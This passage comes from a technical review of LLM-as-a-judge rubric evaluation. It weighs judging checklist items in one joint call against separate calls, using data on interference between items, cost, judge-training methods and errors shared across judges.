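| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% / 36% | 72.0% / 25% | 70.1% / 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% / 8% | 71.1% / 12% | 60.9% / 24% |

Qwen3-32B was the most consistent judge on HealthBench, but at least one of its verdicts changed in 64% of conversations. All of its verdicts matched in the other 36%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 50%, because the test set was a tenth of the data, or about 50 conversations. The agreement figures for the other two datasets aren't directly comparable, because a judge's verdicts can differ in more ways on a five-point scale than on a yes/no question.

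Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Among the Qwen models, agreement rose with size on HealthBench but fell on ResearchQA. All four judges have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that many evaluators use.

Random variation between runs explains little of this. When the team repeated evaluations with different random seeds, every judge repeated at least 98% of its verdicts. If the verdicts on ten atoms changed independently, 98% agreement on each would still give an exact match of about 82%, far above what the team observed. Other judges may be less repeatable. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only about 87% of its verdicts in the spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. For a judge like that, 88.7% agreement between the two designs would not be evidence of interference.

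### More atoms, a new order and irrelevant atoms

The team also drew random lists of two, four and eight atoms and compared the scores from one joint call with those from separate calls. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's scores differed by an average of 0.203 points with two atoms in the list, 0.335 with four and 0.362 with eight. Most of the increase came between two and four atoms.

On HealthBench, the length of the list hardly affected individual verdicts. Qwen3-32B's agreement with its verdicts from separate calls was 89.5% with two atoms in the call, 88.2% with four and 88.4% with eight. Adding one other atom changed about a tenth of its verdicts, and adding six more changed few others. Splitting a ten-atom call into five calls of two would therefore probably remove little of this judge's interference on yes/no atoms. Exact match, which requires every verdict in the list to agree, fell from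 79.6% with two atoms to 35.0% with eight, mainly because a longer list has more verdicts that can change.

Reordering the list had nearly as large an effect as moving from separate to joint calls. Over five random orders, Qwen3-32B's agreement on HealthBench was 90.0% and its exact match was 41.7%. On ResearchQA, they were 74.0% and 22.0%. Llama-3.1-8B was less stable on HealthBench, with agreement of 78.3% and an exact match of 17.8%.

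Irrelevant atoms changed verdicts too. The team added atoms from unrelated conversations at a noise ratio of 40% and compared the verdicts on the original atoms before and after. Qwen3-32B's verdicts agreed 89.2% of the time on HealthBench and 72.6% on ResearchQA, with exact-match rates of 42% and 20%. A judge that followed its instructions perfectly would score 100% on both measures, since the added atoms are unrelated to the response.

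### Whether the changes cluster

Halo and anchoring should move several verdicts on the same response together. One way to look for this is to compare the observed exact match with the rate expected if verdicts changed independently. For eight atoms with a per-atom agreement of 88.4%, the expected rate is 0.884⁸, or 37.3%. Clustering would push the observed exact match above that.

The full checklists are a poor basis for this comparison because their sizes vary. Short checklists match more easily than long ones, which raises the overall exact match even if the changes are independent. The random lists of a fixed size avoid this problem. With eight atoms, the results are:

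| Judge | HealthBench: observed | HealthBench: if independent | ResearchQA: observed | ResearchQA: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 25.5% | 21.6% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.5% | 34.0% | 24.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 37.3% | 21.6% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 9.0% |

On HealthBench, the changes look nearly independent for all four judges. On ResearchQA, they cluster for the three Qwen models, whose exact match is about 1.5 to 2 times the figure expected if the changes were independent. Llama-3.1-8B's exact match is below that figure, at 2.7%, but the ResearchQA percentages are all multiples of 1/37, so they probably come from 37 responses, and 2.7% would be one response. With four atoms, Llama's exact match was slightly above the independent figure, at 32.4% compared with 29.8%.

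A shared call doesn't necessarily produce verdict changes that cluster by response. On HealthBench, the changes are mostly scattered across responses, which is more harmful under a strict "all of" rule. Mistakes that the judge makes in both designs could still be highly correlated, but the comparison can't detect this because those verdicts don't change.

### How one analysis could affect the next

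To see how interference might arise, the team averaged the attention of Qwen3-14B over ten joint calls on ResearchQA. Attention is the weight a language model gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. While writing the analysis of one atom, the judge gave 62.3% of its attention to what it had already written in that analysis. On average, it gave 3.9% to each of the other analyses and 1.8% to the wording of each of the other atoms. The strongest link they highlight is from the second analysis to the first, at 16.8%.

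The judge attended more to its own earlier analyses than to the other atoms on the list, which fits anchoring. But longer passages tend to get more attention, and the analyses were probably longer than the atoms. Attention also shows only where the model drew information from, not whether that information changed the verdict. When the team trained the judge to resist interference, attention to the other analyses fell and the verdicts became more stable, which somewhat strengthens the case for anchoring.

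Anchoring on earlier scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B was the least consistent judge in most of these tests, yet it was the only one of eight models for which Kapetanovic and colleagues found no clear effect of a prior score. Its average grade moved by less than 0.01 points.

One of the team's examples shows what interference can look like. The response to a FLASK question about the term for managing ethical issues through policies and programs was "business ethics management", with no source cited. In separate calls, Qwen3-14B gave the response 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factuality. In the joint call, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The model's explanations also changed, from describing the concept as accurate but unsupported to stating that the response gave no factual evidence at all.

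This looks more like a contrast between the two scores, since a halo would have pushed both the same way. The scores sum to 6 in both designs, so an evaluator who tracked only the average would have missed the change. If the rule required at least 3 on each, the response would pass with separate calls and fail with a joint one.

The example isn't typical, however. For Qwen3-14B on FLASK, the changes in a response's three scores added up to 1.32 points on average, ignoring direction, and the total score changed by 1.21. Rises and falls canceled only about 9% of the movement. Random directions would probably cancel a fifth or more, even though only one score changed on many responses. So when several scores on a response change, they tend to move in the same direction. A halo effect could cause this, and so could a judge that becomes stricter or more lenient toward the whole response in a joint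 call.

### A changed verdict may be a better one

The main objection to the case for separate calls is that a changed verdict doesn't show which design was wrong. Qwen3-32B changed 11.3% of its HealthBench verdicts between joint and separate judging. When the verdict on a yes/no atom changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the error rates of the two designs add up to at least 11.3%. But joint judging could be 11 points less accurate than separate judging, or 11 points more accurate.

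The team treats the separate verdict as the standard but acknowledges that related atoms can sometimes provide useful context. In the paracetamol rule, for example, the liver disease atom might help the judge assess the overdose atom. Hu and colleagues tried something similar by adding the definitions of other qualities to the prompt. This was one of several remedies that helped to varying degrees, but none had a consistently large effect.

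The objection is weaker against the reordering and noise results. Every order of a list contains the same atoms, so any helpful context is available each time, and atoms from an unrelated conversation don't help in judging the response. Qwen3-32B changed 10% of its HealthBench verdicts when the order changed. One verdict in each changed pair is wrong, so its error rate averaged over the two orders is at least 5%, whatever the correct answers are. With separate calls, verdicts can't depend on the order of the atoms because each call contains only one.

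Separate calls may still be wrong on the same atoms. The verdicts that flip with the order are probably the borderline ones, and a separate call could get a borderline atom wrong every time. The invariance condition wouldn't reveal this, because it tests only for consistency. A judge that answered yes to every atom would pass all four tests and would approve the dangerous overdose advice.

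## The case for one call covering the whole checklist

Supporters of joint judging argue that a changed verdict may be a better one. They say that seeing the whole checklist gives the judge more information, that any loss of accuracy is small, and that separate calls waste money on rereading the same response. Lee and colleagues used joint calls in CheckEval, and Zhou and Tan offer both joint and separate calls in their library without comparing them.

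### What the whole list adds

The paracetamol reply never names the drug. In a joint call, the judge can resolve "it" and "tablets" once and apply that reading to every atom. In separate calls, the judge has to resolve them again for each atom, and it may interpret them as paracetamol for atom 1 and ibuprofen for atom 2.

Checking every atom in one call can make the verdict on an "all of" rule more accurate, even if the judge is no more accurate on individual atoms, by concentrating its errors in fewer replies. It isn't clear that real joint calls concentrate errors this way, since the verdict changes on HealthBench were scattered across responses.

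Conditions are a better argument for joint judging. Suppose the rule also had the atoms "if the reply suggests alternating paracetamol with ibuprofen, it explains how to space the doses" and "the reply suggests no other painkiller". Both depend on whether the reply suggests ibuprofen. A joint call lets the judge answer that question once and use the answer for both atoms, where separate calls could produce inconsistent answers. The clinician exception doesn't support joint judging, because code applies it and the judge doesn't need it to decide atoms 1 to 5. Seeing it could even make the judge lenient about the overdose advice if the judge takes the user for a clinician.

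*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, which measured interference, concedes that related atoms can also supply useful context and that its framework can't distinguish such context from harmful interference.

A blog post, *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025), turns the idea into a rule of thumb that separate calls should be used only for qualities the judge can assess without knowing its verdicts on the others. The post suggests identifying these qualities by looking for uncorrelated scores, but it assumes without checking that its own six qualities, which include both "depth" and "level of detail", are largely independent. Correlated scores are also a poor reason to judge atoms together, because a halo effect produces them too.

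### What separate calls cost

Rao and Callison-Burch ran both designs on the same material for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Their 5,003 response-criterion pairs come from 1,021 texts, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies, learner essays and dialogue turns. They drew the texts from seven public benchmarks with human judgments and sorted them into nine sets, or panels. Two panels have only yes/no atoms, while most criteria in the other seven use graded scales.

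The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their vendors' faster and cheaper tiers. The separate calls ran on September 19, 2026, and the joint calls ran eight days later. Both used the same criterion texts and order of answer options. Each joint request listed the criteria, then gave the text once.

Vendors bill by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The table shows the ratio of tokens used in separate judging to tokens used in joint judging.

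| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Prompt tokens | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Output tokens | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cost as billed | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| Cost without prompt caching | 2.36 | 1.79 | 1.83 (at list prices) |

Gemini's bill is the easiest to follow because Gemini reported no cached tokens. It charged $0.75 per million prompt tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. The separate calls used 10.97 million prompt tokens ($8.23) and 3.30 million output tokens ($12.36), for a total of $20.59. The joint calls used 3.70 million prompt tokens ($2.78) and 2.33 million output tokens ($8.74), for a total of $11.52.

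Output accounts for most of the cost in both designs, and joint judging saves little of it because the judge still has to reason about each atom and explain its verdict. Gemini wrote about 659 output tokens per atom in separate calls and 466 in joint ones. Nearly all of the saving came from reasoning, which fell by about a third, while the explanations and verdicts became slightly longer. The judge may reason less because it makes sense of the text only once, or because it checks each atom less carefully.

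Prompt tokens fall further, but not to a fifth, because a joint request contains all the atoms and longer instructions. Caching narrows the cost gap for Luna and DeepSeek. When many requests begin with the same text, the provider can store the processed form of that text and charge less for reusing it. Luna's provider served 80% of the prompt tokens in the separate calls from its cache. DeepSeek's ratio of 1.23 is probably too low to generalize from, because the routing service OpenRouter sent the joint calls to a different mix of providers than the separate calls, and that mix charged more relative to DeepSeek's list prices.

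Joint judging saves more as the number of atoms grows. With Gemini, judging atoms separately cost 1.33 times as much as judging them jointly on HealthBench, which had two atoms per reply, and 2.47 times as much on a dialogue panel with ten.

It should also grow with the length of the response, and the texts in this comparison were short, with none over 1,114 words on the seven graded panels. At Gemini's prices, checking a 49,400-token record of a coding agent's work against five atoms costs 18.5 cents for reading the record five times, or 3.7 cents for reading it once. If the output per atom stays at the averages above, the totals before instructions are about 19.8 cents and 4.6 cents, a ratio of 4.3.

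Putting the text before the atom in each prompt could remove much of that difference, because later calls could then reuse the text. Rao and Callison-Burch put the atom first in their separate requests, so the requests for one text shared only their opening instructions, and nearly all of Luna's requests were billed in full for the text. Luna's provider charges $0.25 per million tokens to store text and $0.02 to reuse it, so five readings of a long record would cost about 1.3 times as much as one, provided that the first call fills the cache before the others start.

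Separate calls can also be faster. The blog post compared one call covering six qualities with six parallel calls, and the parallel calls cut response time by about 38%. They used 241% more input tokens and 140% more output tokens, and the post didn't measure accuracy. A failed joint call also loses more verdicts. DeepSeek lost nine verdicts when nine separate requests failed, and 24 when five joint requests failed.

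The cheapest judges in the study can only check all the criteria in one request. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, judged the nine panels this way for about six cents. It writes no explanations that could anchor a later verdict, but its questions still share a request, and Rao and Callison-Burch did not test whether they influence one another.

### When the verdicts serve as a training reward

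The number of calls matters most when a judge supplies the reward for training another model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the training method generated eight responses to each question and favored those that scored above the rest of their group. One pass through the 17,011 medical questions would produce about 136,000 responses. If the judge had to check ten atoms per response, it would need about 1.36 million calls to check them separately, or 136,000 to check all ten together.

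The researchers trained two small models with each of two judges and tested them on four benchmarks. Joint judging gave the higher average score in only 6 of the 16 comparisons, but the losses were mostly small. On average, joint judging lowered the score by 1.2 points out of 100 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and by 0.4 points with the stronger gpt-oss-20b. It also gave responses in the same group identical rewards more often, which left the model fewer differences to learn from.

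With a capable judge, then, joint calls may be good enough for training. They may still not be good enough for a safety rule, where one wrong verdict can pass a dangerous reply and averaging can't correct it.

### Training the judge to ignore the other atoms

An evaluator who controls the judge's weights could try to make one call give the same verdicts as separate calls. The interference team's method for this, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), uses the model's own judgments from separate calls as anchors and needs no human labels.

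At each training step, the student (the model being trained) judges all of a response's atoms in one call, writing an analysis and a verdict for each. Software then separates the analyses from the rest of the output, including the verdicts. A second copy of the model, the teacher, processes each analysis with only the matching atom in its prompt. The teacher's next-token probabilities show how the analysis would probably read without the other atoms, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

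The teacher changes slowly. If θ stands for the student's weights and φ for the teacher's, each step sets

φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ.

This gives the student a steadier target. The team also worried that a student anchored directly to its current judgments would reinforce its own biases.

Training minimizes a sum of two losses:

L = L_distill + 0.4 × L_preserve.

L_distill measures how much the student's next-token probabilities, computed with every atom in the prompt, differ from the teacher's, computed with only the relevant atom. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, averaged over all tokens in the analyses. L_preserve is a similar average over the remaining tokens, except that the teacher's prompt also contains every atom. Without L_preserve, the model lost the ability to produce structured output within tens of training steps.

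L_preserve covers the verdicts, so neither loss directly pushes a joint verdict to match the separate one. Any gain in consistency must come mainly through the analyses, which suggests that much of the interference also passes through them. The team also shuffled the atoms at every step and sometimes added irrelevant ones, so that the student would learn to ignore the order and the irrelevant atoms.

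The table shows the share of responses on which every joint verdict matched the separate one, before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

The gains are large on the two datasets with graded scores and smaller on HealthBench, the only one with yes/no atoms. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, didn't improve there, and its agreement on individual atoms fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The team attributes this to the judge already being fairly consistent and to yes/no verdicts giving a coarser training signal. The model did improve slightly in other HealthBench tests, such as reordering, where exact match rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. The HealthBench results are the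 most relevant to pass-or-fail rules, and even the best of the trained judges changed at least one verdict in 62% of conversations there.

A simpler approach than SARA is to join the outputs of separate calls into one long answer and fine-tune the model to reproduce it. With Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA, this was as good as SARA at making the two designs agree. Exact match was 54%, compared with 52% for SARA, a difference of two responses in a test set of about 100. SARA's advantage was that it changed the model less. After training, its separate verdicts matched those of the untrained model 92.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for fine-tuning. Its joint verdicts also stayed closer to the untrained model's, but that may not be an advantage, since the training was supposed to change them.

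The skill partly transferred to other datasets. Training Qwen3-14B only on ResearchQA raised its agreement on FLASK from 72.2% to 82.0%, slightly above the 80.3% it reached when trained on FLASK itself. On HealthBench, agreement rose from 87.4% to 89.0%, but exact match stayed at 34%.

SARA can also train a judge to repeat in a joint call the mistakes it makes in separate calls. Before training, Qwen3-8B's verdicts on HealthBench matched GPT-4.1's 77.3% of the time in joint calls and 72.9% in separate calls. Training lowered the joint figure to 73.1%, while the other three judges' joint verdicts moved slightly closer to GPT-4.1's. So the useful context in a joint call may matter in practice, at least for a small judge, though this comparison relies on another model's verdicts.

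Trained judges write longer analyses, which offsets part of the saving from using one call. Qwen3-32B's average joint output on HealthBench rose from 466 to 762 tokens. The method also depends on finding where each atom's analysis begins and ends. When Qwen3-14B reasoned freely before answering, as many current models do, exact match on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%.

### Small groups of atoms

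An evaluator can also split a long checklist into a few calls of several atoms each. The best test of this against human labels is in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark pairs 2,458 atoms with long outputs from AI agents. The outputs include research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and records of coding work, which average 49,400. Six judges checked a fifth of the benchmark with different numbers of atoms per call.

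On the research reports, grouping atoms changed accuracy only slightly, in both directions. On the coding records, every judge lost accuracy once a call held four or five atoms, often by more than 10 percentage points. The figures average accuracy on met and unmet atoms, so a shift towards yes verdicts can't inflate them much. A fifth of the coding part is only about 170 atoms, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but a drop across all six judges is unlikely to be due to chance.

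Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to how evidence is spread through a coding record. One atom may require checking every tool call, while another depends on an error and its later repair, so the judge has to search the same long text several times. This complicates the economic argument for joint judging, because it did the most damage on long records, where it also saves the most.

Small groups may not help much for short responses either, because most of the interference on HealthBench appeared with just two atoms in the call. But the interference team drew its groups at random. It would be more useful to know whether grouping atoms by content works better, for example by putting the liver disease and overdose atoms in one call and the clinician exception in another.

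OpenAI has published advice on a related choice, how many whole rules to put in one prompt. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content under a policy the developer writes. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which OpenAI prepared with the online safety organization ROOST, says that the model can apply several policies at once but that adding policies causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". The guide gives no figures and recommends testing the effect of adding and removing policies.

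The guide also discusses policy length, which is easy to confuse with the number of rules. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 works best. For a long policy with several categories, OpenAI suggests compressing each to 300 to 600 tokens. It also tells developers to state which policy takes precedence when two conflict. Developers who judge each policy in its own call have to code that precedence themselves, which is probably safer when the order is fixed and harder when it depends on context.

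### Shuffled orders and pooled votes

If a verdict depends on the order of the atoms, the judge could check the list in several random orders and take a majority vote on each atom. This should remove some errors caused by position, but it would not fix an error that appears in every order.

Shuffling the atoms can remove only part of some position effects. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, joint judging made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct return yes more often at every position in the list, with a larger increase in the early and middle positions than near the end. Shuffling would spread the extra yes verdicts evenly over the atoms, but the judge would still be too lenient overall.

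The available experiments test parts of this design. The interference team compared verdicts across random orders and used shuffling in training, but did not pool the votes. Peng and colleagues pooled votes from repeats of the same call. This raised accuracy, more on coding records than on research reports, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. Pooling votes from shuffled orders might improve accuracy more than pooling plain repeats, because the votes might be less alike, but neither experiment tested this.

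For short texts, cost is a serious objection to pooling three joint calls. They cost three times as much as one, while Gemini's separate calls cost only 1.79 times as much on average and 2.47 times as much with ten atoms. An evaluator who can afford three joint calls could instead give each atom its own call, which removes the order effect completely. Pooling makes more sense for long records without caching, where five separate calls would cost about 4.3 times as much as one joint call.

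### Evidence before verdicts

The judge could also quote the passages relevant to each atom before giving any verdict. For atom 5, it would quote "If you take too many, call a doctor if you start to feel ill", which would make it easier to notice that the reply doesn't say to get help at once. At that stage, there is no verdict yet to anchor the others. The judge could still go wrong by overlooking or misreading a passage, and it would have nothing to quote for an atom about something absent from the reply.

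The closest test concerns explanations instead of quotations. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared judges that explained before giving a verdict, judges that explained afterward, and judges that gave only a verdict. All of them checked one atom per call. Judges that gave the verdict first were the most accurate in five of eight settings and produced the best trained model in 12 of 16. They recognized more met atoms than judges that explained first but also missed more unmet ones, so part of the difference is leniency. For a rule about overdoses, the harm from those extra misses outweighs the benefit of recognizing more met atoms.

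The researchers suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate explanation can anchor its own verdict. If so, asking for free-form analysis first could add errors even in a separate call. Literal quotations carry less of this risk because software can check that the quoted words occur in the response. OpenAI likewise advises developers to have gpt-oss-safeguard decide first and then briefly justify the decision, but that model reasons in a hidden channel before it writes its verdict.

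## The case that shared misreadings survive separate calls

Separate calls hide the other atoms from the judge, but every call still uses the same model, response and wording. If the mistakes that matter come from those, splitting a checklist into more calls costs more and mostly repeats the same mistakes.

For example, a judge may mistake the paracetamol tablets for ibuprofen because the name is missing. In separate calls, it reads the same two messages before each verdict, so it can repeat the mistake and get atoms 1, 2 and 3 all wrong, as in a joint call.

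Separate calls do help if the judge misreads the reply only by chance, because each call is another opportunity to read it correctly. How much they help depends on how often the judge's verdict changes when it rereads the same text.

### A second call rarely corrects the first

Suppose a judge gets 10% of its yes/no verdicts wrong, and judging everything a second time changes 2% of all verdicts. If the error rate stays at 10%, half of the changes correct an error and half introduce one. The second call therefore corrects one in ten of the original errors and repeats the rest.

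Several judges rarely change their verdicts when called again. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, GPT-5.5 judged each criterion three times independently, and 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the majority of the three, so any two calls would differ on about 2.5% of criteria. If each call had a 10% error rate, the second would correct about one in eight of the first call's errors. The four judges in the interference tests repeated at least 98% of their verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that repeatability varied more among five commercial judges on HealthBench criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5, run at the least random setting, never changed a verdict, while GPT-6 Luna's verdicts differed in 8.6% of pairs of runs.

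A judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs more often than Qwen2.5-7B did (97.3% versus 92.3% of the time), but its scores were further from the human ratings. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays several times each. Averaging the repeats made the scores steadier but not more accurate.

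The misreading model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much correlation would remain with separate calls. In that model, the judge misreads 8% of replies, and errors on two atoms have a correlation of 0.47. If the same replies mislead the judge in every call, the correlation stays at 0.47. Suppose instead that slightly more replies are misleading, but each one misleads the judge in only nine calls out of ten, so 8% of readings are still wrong. Two calls then read a reply differently 1.6% of the time, and the correlation falls only to 0.42. If each misleading reply misleads the judge only half the time, and 8% of readings are still wrong, two calls differ on 8% of replies and the correlation falls to 0.22. Almost half of the correlation would therefore remain even with a fairly unstable judge.

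This may be too pessimistic, because separate calls, unlike repeated ones, each contain a different atom, whose wording might lead the judge to the right reading. For example, atom 2 closely matches the reply's "at least four hours between doses", which could show the judge what the tablets are even if atom 1 didn't.

A different model might be a better check than another call to the same one. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the average standard deviation of scores was 0.095 points across two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.439 points across five different judges. But judges can disagree widely overall and still make the same mistakes.

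### Different judges repeat the same errors

Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the 12 most confident errors that Jev made on each of their seven graded panels, 84 in all. In separate calls, the three language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%).

Some of those repeats can occur without a shared misreading. If all the judges are harsher than the human raters, they will often choose the same low level. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch worked out how many repeats to expect if the errors were independent. For each error, they looked at the other texts with the same human label on the same criterion and counted how often each judge gave them that same wrong answer. Say Jev put an essay at level 1 for grammar and the raters put it at level 2. If Gemini gives level 1 to half of the other level-2 essays, it would repeat Jev's mistake half the time if their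 errors were independent. Over all 252 verdicts, this baseline is 50.3%. The rest of the overlap comes from something about the particular texts, or their labels, that makes Jev and the language models differ from the raters in the same way.

Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave a similar result. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with a baseline of 47.9%.

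HealthBench has yes/no criteria, so its results are closest to the atoms of a rule. Rao and Callison-Burch picked 12 of Jev's most confident errors there, and the language models repeated them in 32 of 36 verdicts, where independent errors would give 10. Across all 92 of Jev's errors on that panel, the models repeated the error in 55.8% of verdicts, against a baseline of 27.5%. The most confident errors thus exaggerate the overlap, but the overall rate is still twice the baseline. For the Decider's 12 errors, the language models repeated the error in 13 of 18 verdicts when the Decider had wrongly said yes and in only 3 of 18 when it had wrongly said no. This pattern is worrying for a safety rule, although 12 errors is a very small sample.

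Interference between criteria probably didn't cause most of these errors. Jev always judges all of a text's criteria in one request, but language models that saw one criterion at a time gave the same wrong answers. The result barely changed when the models judged whole checklists in one call, and 96.8% of their verdicts repeated Jev's most confident errors. The figure was 97.2% when the models reasoned for longer and 94.8% with each vendor's more expensive model.

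Not all of the 84 errors are clear mistakes. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Rater disagreement can't explain the HealthBench result, because the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors there.

In other cases the raters agreed but seem to have followed a convention that isn't in the criterion. One criterion is whether a chatbot's reply makes good use of a given fact. In 18 cases the dataset supplied no fact, and the human label was always "met". Jev answered "not met" in 16 of them, and each language model did so in 12 or 13. "Not met" is arguably the more natural reading. The Decider matched the human label in 16. The criterion doesn't specify how to label a reply when there is no fact to use, and extra calls can't settle that.

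Studies outside rubric grading have found similar overlap. In Kohli's panel, all nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite two 2025 studies. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even across providers. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Better judges make fewer errors, but another model may be less likely to catch them.

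### Why cascades gained so little

In a cascade, a cheap judge checks everything and passes its least confident verdicts to a more expensive judge, the fallback. Both judges' answers are the same on the verdicts that the cascade passes on, so it can beat its fallback only on the ones it keeps:

gain over the fallback = share kept × (cheap judge's accuracy on kept verdicts − fallback's accuracy on the same verdicts).

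On HealthBench, the best cascade with Jev first and Gemini as the fallback kept 270 of Jev's 406 verdicts. Among those 270, only Jev was right on 18 and only Gemini was right on 10, a net gain of 8 verdicts, or 2.0 percentage points of the 406. This was the largest gain over the best single judge in the main runs, but a split of 18 to 10 could easily be chance.

The largest gain rose to 2.7 points when the language models reasoned for longer. That figure is optimistic because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold on the same data they used to measure the gain. When they chose it on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, the best cascade in the main runs gained 1.5 points.

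Jev's confidence helps identify its errors on most panels, as a cascade requires. But the language models are most likely to share the errors Jev makes with high confidence. In the top confidence band on the graded panels, language models repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of Jev's errors, depending on the panel. The cascade keeps these verdicts, but sending them to the fallback would rarely have fixed them. Voting didn't fix them either, since the median verdict of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 most confident errors.

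When the Decider ran first, cascades with the same fallbacks gained at most 1.7 points, partly for a different reason. The Decider was already the most accurate single judge on six of the nine panels, so the fallback could add little.

### From errors between judges to errors between atoms

These results concern several judges on one atom. They suggest that many wrong verdicts depend on the text and the criterion, not on chance or the other atoms in the call. Such an error will probably recur when the atom gets its own call. But the results don't show whether errors on different atoms cluster in the same responses.

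Suppose several judges each check five atoms on 100 replies, and all of them get the same 50 verdicts wrong, ten for each atom. The errors are perfectly correlated between judges. If the errors fall on 50 different replies, the correlation between errors on any two atoms is −0.11, and each judge gets every atom right on 50 replies. If they fall on just ten replies, that correlation is 1, and each judge gets every atom right on 90 replies.

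Misreading a reply tends to produce several wrong verdicts on that reply, because several atoms depend on the same passage. Misreading an atom is more likely to produce one wrong verdict on each of many replies. But if an ambiguous word appears in several atoms, as "clearly" does in the paracetamol rule, misreading it can also produce several wrong verdicts on the same reply.

No published study appears to have measured how errors on different atoms of the same response correlate when each atom has its own call. Zhu's figure of 0.063 comes from joint calls. Three of Zhu's 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors, which suggests that many of the errors came from the content of particular checklists. Those errors would probably still occur if each atom were checked in a separate call.

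*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, one of two related studies that used separate calls, found almost no leftover redundancy between the criteria with the least similar wording after adjusting for response quality. The share of these pairs with any leftover redundancy was within 0.7 percentage points of the chance rate. However, the adjustment could remove the errors that separate calls are supposed to prevent, because a response that the judge misreads and wrongly fails on most criteria looks like a poor response.

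Sunkavalli measured the correlation between sub-scores for the same essay after accounting for the essay's estimated quality. Scoring each trait in its own call halved this correlation. So the shared call seems to have caused about half of it, and the rest is consistent with the judge forming an overall impression again in every call. These essays were scored on a scale, and a yes/no atom may leave less room for a general impression.

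Rao and Callison-Burch ran both designs on the same human-labeled pairs, so their data could be used to answer the question more directly. One could count how often errors on two criteria of the same text occur together in each design.

### When the criterion is reversed

A judge can also fail to apply the atom it is given. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, had a language model rewrite a criterion for each to mean the opposite, and checked the rewrites by hand. The conversation and the reply stayed the same, so the verdict should have flipped. It flipped for only 16.8% of replies written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA.

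Both figures come from one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and old by 2026 standards. A diagram of the set-up shows the judge receiving one criterion at a time, although Bagaria and colleagues don't separately state that the reversal test worked this way. If it did, no other atom could have affected the judge's verdicts.

In most of the failures, the judge answered "not met" to both the criterion and its opposite. This happened for 82.4% of Gemma's replies and 64.7% of LLaMA's. The judge may lean towards answering "not met", but both verdicts can also be correct if the rewritten criterion isn't a strict negation. A reply that never mentions overdoses fails both "tells the user to get help at once" and "tells the user to wait", so some of the hand-checked pairs may not have called for opposite verdicts.

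The second test largely avoids this problem. It kept the criterion fixed and compared two replies, one written to meet it and one to break it. Over 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% for each. We can infer little about current judges from this result, but it shows that a weak judge can do badly with only one criterion to check.

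A judge that tends to answer no can also make clustered errors without misreading anything, even when it checks each atom in a separate call. It may give several wrong verdicts on a reply that meets all five atoms, but few on a reply that meets none.

### Clearer wording and human agreement

If ambiguous wording causes some shared errors, rewriting it should help. Han and Kim tested a way to do this without human labels. A panel of five judges from three companies scored texts against rubrics that an editing model had split into smaller criteria. The editing model then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

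On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the judges agreed more with one another after the rewrite. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose by 0.069, while rewriting the other criteria barely changed it. But the clearer wording brought the judges no closer to the experts. The panel's rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

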